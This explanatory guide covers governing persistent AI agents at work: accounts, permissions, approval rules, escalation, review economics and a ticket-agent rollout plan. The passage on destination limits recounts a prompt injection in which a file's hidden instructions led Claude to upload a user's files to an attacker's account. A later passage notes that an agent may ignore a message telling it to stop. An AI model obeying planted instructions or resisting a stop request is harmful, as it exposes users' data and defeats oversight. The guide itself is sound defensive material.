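An agent should have its own account in every system it uses. If it logs in as Maria from customer service, it can open everything she can, its mistakes appear in the log under her name, and nobody can lock it out without locking her out too. In Cowork, the agent gets a temporary pass for each session, with fewer rights than the user has, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's access. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identity or inherit the user's. For a job that runs every hour, regardless of who is on shift, a separate identity seems clearly better. It takes some of an administrator's time and may require another software licence.

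That account should start with read-only permission. The operator then adds a permission only if the job fails without it. A triage agent needs to change labels but not to delete tickets. Many systems allow finer choices than "read" and "write". Cowork, for example, can open a folder as read-only, as read and write, or as read and write without deleting. The drawback of a narrow permission is that a person has to do the last step by hand.

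Limits on where an agent can send data are easy to get wrong, because the operator has to consider everything somebody could do through each approved address. Anthropic's Cowork could send data only to approved addresses, including one of Anthropic's own that the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use that address to steal files. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account, and the filter allowed it because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the session's own credential. Any operator who approves a file-sharing site has the same problem, because an attacker can open an account there too.

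Credentials should expire so that a forgotten agent eventually loses access. Expiry can also stop an agent that is still needed, so the software should warn a named person two weeks before the credentials expire.

The model's bill and any money the agent can spend should have separate caps. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* notes that a budget sets a limit but doesn't authorize a purchase. Someone who sets $100 for a coffee maker may only want suggestions. The same guide points out that telling an agent to keep something private doesn't restrict its access. To restrict it, the operator has to disconnect the app.

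Containment can make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside its virtual machine. Administrators can fetch the logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this isn't live monitoring. But tight limits can also reduce the need for supervision. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to the user's working folder and blocked its network access by default, permission prompts fell by 84%.

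Anthropic also found that standard security components held up while its own additions failed, including the address filter in the upload case. A small company should therefore prefer the roles and permissions already built into its helpdesk to a filter that an employee writes.

### What Dots and Duet leave to the user

Dots and Duet both come with rules about what they may do alone, and these rules show two ways to divide decisions between the maker, the user and the software. Neither was designed to run a company's ticket queue, and Duet's preview excludes business plans.

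| | OpenAI's Dots | Anthropic's Duet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work nobody asked for | Can read permitted sources and save private notes, but can't send messages, change content through plugins or control a browser | Background routines follow the same rules as other work |
| Needs the user's approval | Changing passwords, permanently deleting data, purchases | Messages, payments, signatures, deletions, new accounts |
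| Barred even with approval | | Using someone else's account, trading securities, moving money between bank accounts |
| Other actions | The user's Custom Rules and a separate check | An automated classifier |

Dots leave more of the rules to the user. Business Standard reports that Custom Rules set what a dot may do alone and when it must ask. These rules can't loosen the limits on unprompted research, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*. Fixed limits are sensible there because nobody is watching when the research happens. Scheduled tasks follow different rules, so a user shouldn't assume that they are also read-only. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. The user still has to write good rules, and in Yan's experiment people who set rules in advance blocked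 fewer unwanted actions than those who approved actions one by one.

Duet's user writes fewer rules and judges more requests. Each request appears on a card that shows the action, destination and content, including the recipients, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026). The card is outside the model, so a web page can't trick the agent into answering it. Payments and new accounts need approval every time. In auto mode, a classifier handles approval for the remaining actions instead of the user, according to The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent*. A card can show that an $80 refund will go to the right customer, but not whether the company owes her the money.

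Accounts differ on whether Duet asks before sending every message. ETV Bharat's *Claude Duet* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying at launch that Duet was designed to ask before it "sends a message". Help Net Security's later report mentions only "potentially sensitive" messages. Under the narrower rule, a routine reply to a customer might go out without Duet asking first. A user can test this by asking Duet to send a harmless message to their own second address.

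Both products keep information from an app after the user disconnects it. Duet's users can delete its history or reset its memory. Dots' users can't view or edit individual memories, so they can remove all of this information only by resetting the dot, which also deletes its conversations and scheduled tasks. After an incident, an operator should save whatever records they can before a reset, which may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

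Defaults matter in companies as well. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, eligible Enterprise workspaces have dots switched on from 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opts out, and each member can have one. A firm with 400 employees could therefore acquire 400 agents without anyone deciding that it should. Workspace agents, which teams share, have a more cautious default. They need a person's approval for any action that changes something, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. But the agent's author can change this setting and is likely to be the person most annoyed by the approval prompts, so a company should have someone else agree to the change.

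### When should the agent ask?

Anthropic explains when an agent should stop with the example of an agent filing travel expenses when the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent can look up the cap in the company's expense policy, if it has access, but only the traveller can decide whether to request an exception. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations like this and rewards it for pausing. Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more. Claude therefore adjusts to difficulty, but these figures don't show whether it asks at the right moments.

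For a recurring job, the operator shouldn't leave this judgement to the model alone, since models are still poor at recognizing when they are about to fail. Software can enforce many of the rules. For example, it can send a ticket to a person, regardless of the model's assessment, if the ticket contains the word "solicitor" or comes from a customer who wrote about the same problem yesterday. Such rules will send some harmless tickets to staff, who will spend a few minutes on each.

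An operator should work out how much staff time escalation will take before choosing the rules. If a company gets 300 tickets a day, escalates 10% of them and needs six minutes for each, escalation takes three hours of staff time a day. At 30% it takes nine hours, which is more than one person's shift, and the escalated tickets begin to wait in a queue of their own.

Every escalation also needs a recipient, a deadline and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. Overnight, the agent should leave the customer's account unchanged, tell the customer when a person will reply, and phone someone only for the few problems that can't wait.

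Approving a procedure once can replace many small approvals. Claude Code's Plan Mode shows the user the whole plan, which they can edit before the agent carries it out. For a recurring task, the equivalent is a written permission such as "send the delivery template to customers whose parcel is in transit". It should name the action, the recipients and an end date, and staff should keep it in a file the agent can't change. Approving one email in a chat shouldn't count as permission to send more like it.

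### When is a review worth its cost?

Checking an agent's reply before it goes out is worthwhile, in money terms, if

error rate × share of errors caught × loss per error > cost of one review

Suppose 2% of replies contain an error that costs $50 on average, and a review costs $0.50, which buys one minute from somebody who costs $30 an hour. Errors then cost $1.00 per reply if nobody reviews them. Everything depends on how many the reviewer catches:

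| Share of errors caught | Where the figure comes from | Loss prevented per reply | Gain or loss after paying for the review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | An optimistic assumption | $0.90 | +$0.40 |
| 57% | Advanced programmers checking silent defects | $0.57 | +$0.07 |
| 39% | All participants in the same study | $0.39 | −$0.11 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers approving commands | $0.14 | −$0.36 |

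The reviewer has to catch half of the errors to break even. The measured catch rates come from programming, and nobody knows how well they carry over to support replies, so an operator should measure their own reviewer's rate by planting mistakes.

Review is easier to justify when errors cost more. If an error costs $500, the reviewer only has to catch 5% of errors for review to break even, and even the testers' rate would prevent $1.36 of losses for each $0.50 spent. So it can make sense to require approval for large refunds even if the reviewer is mediocre.

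An average can also hide which replies deserve the attention. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies a day, 900 answer simple questions, where an error costs $10, and 100 change something on a customer's account, where it costs $410. The average is still $50. With a reviewer who catches half of all errors:

| What the reviewer reads | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
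| All 1,000 replies | $500 | $500 | $0 |
| The 900 simple replies | $450 | $90 | −$360 |
| The 100 account changes | $50 | $410 | +$360 |

The real advantage of reading only the account changes is probably bigger, because a reviewer who makes 100 decisions a day should stay more alert than one who makes 1,000.

Reviewers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, so the formula should subtract the resulting loss from the gain. The loss per error should include what the customer loses, even if the company never pays for it. At the housing charity, a tenant given a wrong deadline could lose their home, and no plausible saving in advisers' time would justify sending an answer about deadlines unreviewed.

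The formula also leaves out what the operator learns from a review. A persistent agent may repeat the same mistake for weeks, so a reviewer who notices it and corrects the instructions can prevent dozens of errors. Review can therefore be worthwhile even when the error rate looks too low to justify it, and checking a sample of the agent's work may be enough.

### How long does sampling take to find an error?

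Suppose an agent runs every hour, 1% of its outputs are wrong, and a person checks one output in 20, chosen at random. The chance that any given run is both wrong and checked is

0.01 × 1/20 = 0.0005

The reviewer therefore sees the first error after an average of 2,000 runs, or 83 days. By then the agent has made about 20 errors. The chance that the reviewer sees no errors in the first six months is roughly 11%. If the reviewer recognizes only half of the errors they read, the average time to the first recognized error doubles to 167 days.

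Choosing the outputs by risk can shorten this a lot without extra work. In 1,000 runs, the reviewer reads 50 outputs, and the agent makes ten errors. Suppose the software can pick out 100 runs that contain half of these errors, for example because the agent marked something "unsure", a source failed to load or a post mentioned a deadline. The reviewer now reads 40 of those 100 and only 10 of the other 900:

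- Errors found among the risky runs: 5 × 40/100 = 2
- Errors found among the rest: 5 × 10/900 = 0.06
- Average wait for the first error: 1,000 / 2.06 = about 490 runs, or 20 days

Reading all 100 risky outputs, plus the same 10 others, would cut the wait to about eight days but take a little over twice the work.

The 10 ordinary outputs are worth reviewing, even though they turn up almost nothing, because they are the only protection against errors that nobody thought to list as risky. Most of Wu's incidents were of that kind. The 10 should include runs that produced no message, or the reviewer will never learn what the agent overlooked.

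Checking riskier outputs more often makes the agent's error rate look higher than it is. In this example, the reviewer would find errors in about 4% of the outputs they read, although the true rate is 1%. To estimate the true rate, the operator has to calculate the error rate for each risk group and weight it by that group's share of all runs.

It makes sense for the reviewer to read every output in the first week and again after any change to the model, the instructions or the sources, and to read only a sample at other times. When every output is read, an error that occurs in 1% of runs will show up after about 100 runs, or four days.

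### A plan for a ticket agent

Suppose an online furniture shop gets 300 tickets each working day, six of them urgent, and wants an agent to sort them and eventually answer the easiest. It could begin by deciding who controls each action:

| Action | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| Read a ticket and that customer's orders | The agent |
| Label a ticket or raise its urgency | The agent |
| Lower an urgency that staff have set | A person |
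| Say where a parcel is, using a fixed template | A person at first, later the agent |
| Send any other reply | A person, who can edit the agent's draft |
| Refund up to $50 | A person, on the agent's proposal |
| Handle larger refunds, injuries, fraud or legal threats | A person, from the start |
| Delete tickets, write to anyone but the customer, or edit its own rules | Nobody, because the agent's account lacks the permission |

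For the first four weeks, the agent labels every ticket, but staff don't see its labels while assigning their own. Seeing them would sway some staff, and the comparison would then overstate how often the agent matches their independent judgment. A second employee settles disagreements without knowing which label came from the agent. The trial covers about 6,000 tickets, 120 of them urgent. If the agent finds 114 of these, its recall is 95%, and the true figure is plausibly between 90% and 98%. After one week, that range would be about twice as wide. The shop should write down the recall it will accept before the trial starts, because people tend to accept any result after a month of work. The main drawback is that the shop gets no benefit from the agent during the trial.

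Next, the agent starts ordering the queue by its labels and drafting replies for staff to send. The share of drafts that staff send unchanged is easy to count but hard to interpret, since it rises both when the drafts improve and when staff stop reading them. Planting errors in some drafts can show whether staff still read them. Someone should also keep reading tickets that the agent marked as routine. If the agent wrongly flags 5% of ordinary tickets, it leaves about 280 tickets a day unflagged, including an urgent one about every three days. Reading a random 20 of these a day would catch an urgent ticket only about every 47 working days, so the shop should first check tickets from customers who wrote again.

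After that, the shop can let the agent answer one type of question alone. Delivery status is a good choice because the answer comes from a database and a wrong one costs little, say $10. Staff should first check every such reply, and if they find an error, they should find its cause and restart the count. After 300 replies without an error, which takes a working week at 60 a day, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of error-free cases. At 1%, errors would cost the shop an average of $0.10 a reply, so it wouldn't be worth paying a reviewer $0.50 a reply, even one who caught every error. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, staff would have to check 3,000 replies without finding an error, which would take 50 working days.

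The agent passes a ticket straight to a person if the customer asks for one, writes a second time about the same problem, or sounds angry. On Taobao, frustrated customers were mostly handed over too late, so the shop should prefer handing over too early. The agent also hands over when it can't link to the policy it relies on or when the order database is down.

The log should let staff reconstruct any reply. For each run, the software records what started it, the versions of the model and the instructions, the notes and policy pages it loaded, every tool request and its result, and who approved what. The agent can't write to this log. The log alone won't alert staff to an attack, though. Anthropic warns that when an attacker steers an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request. The log will also contain customers' personal details, so it needs a deletion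 date.

The shop therefore needs alarms that don't depend on the agent, starting with one for missed runs. Another can go off when the agent flags unusually few tickets as urgent. With the error rates above, it flags about 20 a day. If tickets arrive at random, a day with ten or fewer will happen by chance only about once in 90 working days, so an alarm at that level usually has a cause other than chance. An alarm at 15 or fewer would go off by chance about one day in six, and staff would soon ignore it.

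The shop also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Disabling its helpdesk account will work, but messaging it to stop may not, as Summer Yue found. Tom's Guide warns that after pausing a dot, a user may have to separately stop scheduled tasks and work it has passed to other OpenAI products. The shop should test this shutoff during a busy hour, with replies waiting to go out, and check that none are sent afterwards. Someone on every shift must be allowed to use it without asking a manager.

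Staff then have to sort the queue themselves, which they can do only if they are still in practice. They could triage without the agent for one day a month while it labels the same tickets in the background. This also gives a new comparison of their labels with the agent's on about 300 tickets.

The role expires after 90 days, on the same date as the agent's credentials. Before renewing it, a named owner reads the agent's notes and instructions, removes permissions the agent hasn't used, and reviews the errors found since the last renewal. If the model changes, the old test tickets should be rerun without waiting for the renewal date. If nobody renews the role, the tickets go back to staff. This will annoy people the first time somebody forgets to renew, but without an expiry date the agent could keep answering customers after everyone who understood its job has left. If supervising the agent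 takes longer than sorting the tickets did, the shop should go back to sorting them by hand.

### What official guidance can settle

OpenAI runs persistent agents like OpenClaw internally, and its description of the setup lists several of the same parts, including sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity and observability. For governance and monitoring, Anthropic refers readers to three outside sources. The first is guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre with its US and British counterparts. The second is a project by the US standards agency NIST on the identity and authorization of agents, the issue the shop addressed by giving its agent a separate account. The third is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

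Guidance of this kind can help a company decide which responsibilities to assign and which records to keep, but it can't supply error rates that nobody has measured. Anthropic says there is no rigorous, standardized way to compare how well agents resist prompt injection or how reliably they report uncertainty. Companies test their own systems with their own methods, and no independent body verifies the results. Anthropic wants standards bodies such as NIST to maintain shared tests. Such tests would also help Anthropic sell agents to cautious companies, but it is right that they are missing.

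The shop's escalation rules depend on how well an agent reports uncertainty, and its review budget depends on how many errors its staff catch. A reviewer who catches 14% of errors meets a requirement that "a person must oversee the agent" just as well as one who catches 90%. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to ask how many planted errors each one caught.
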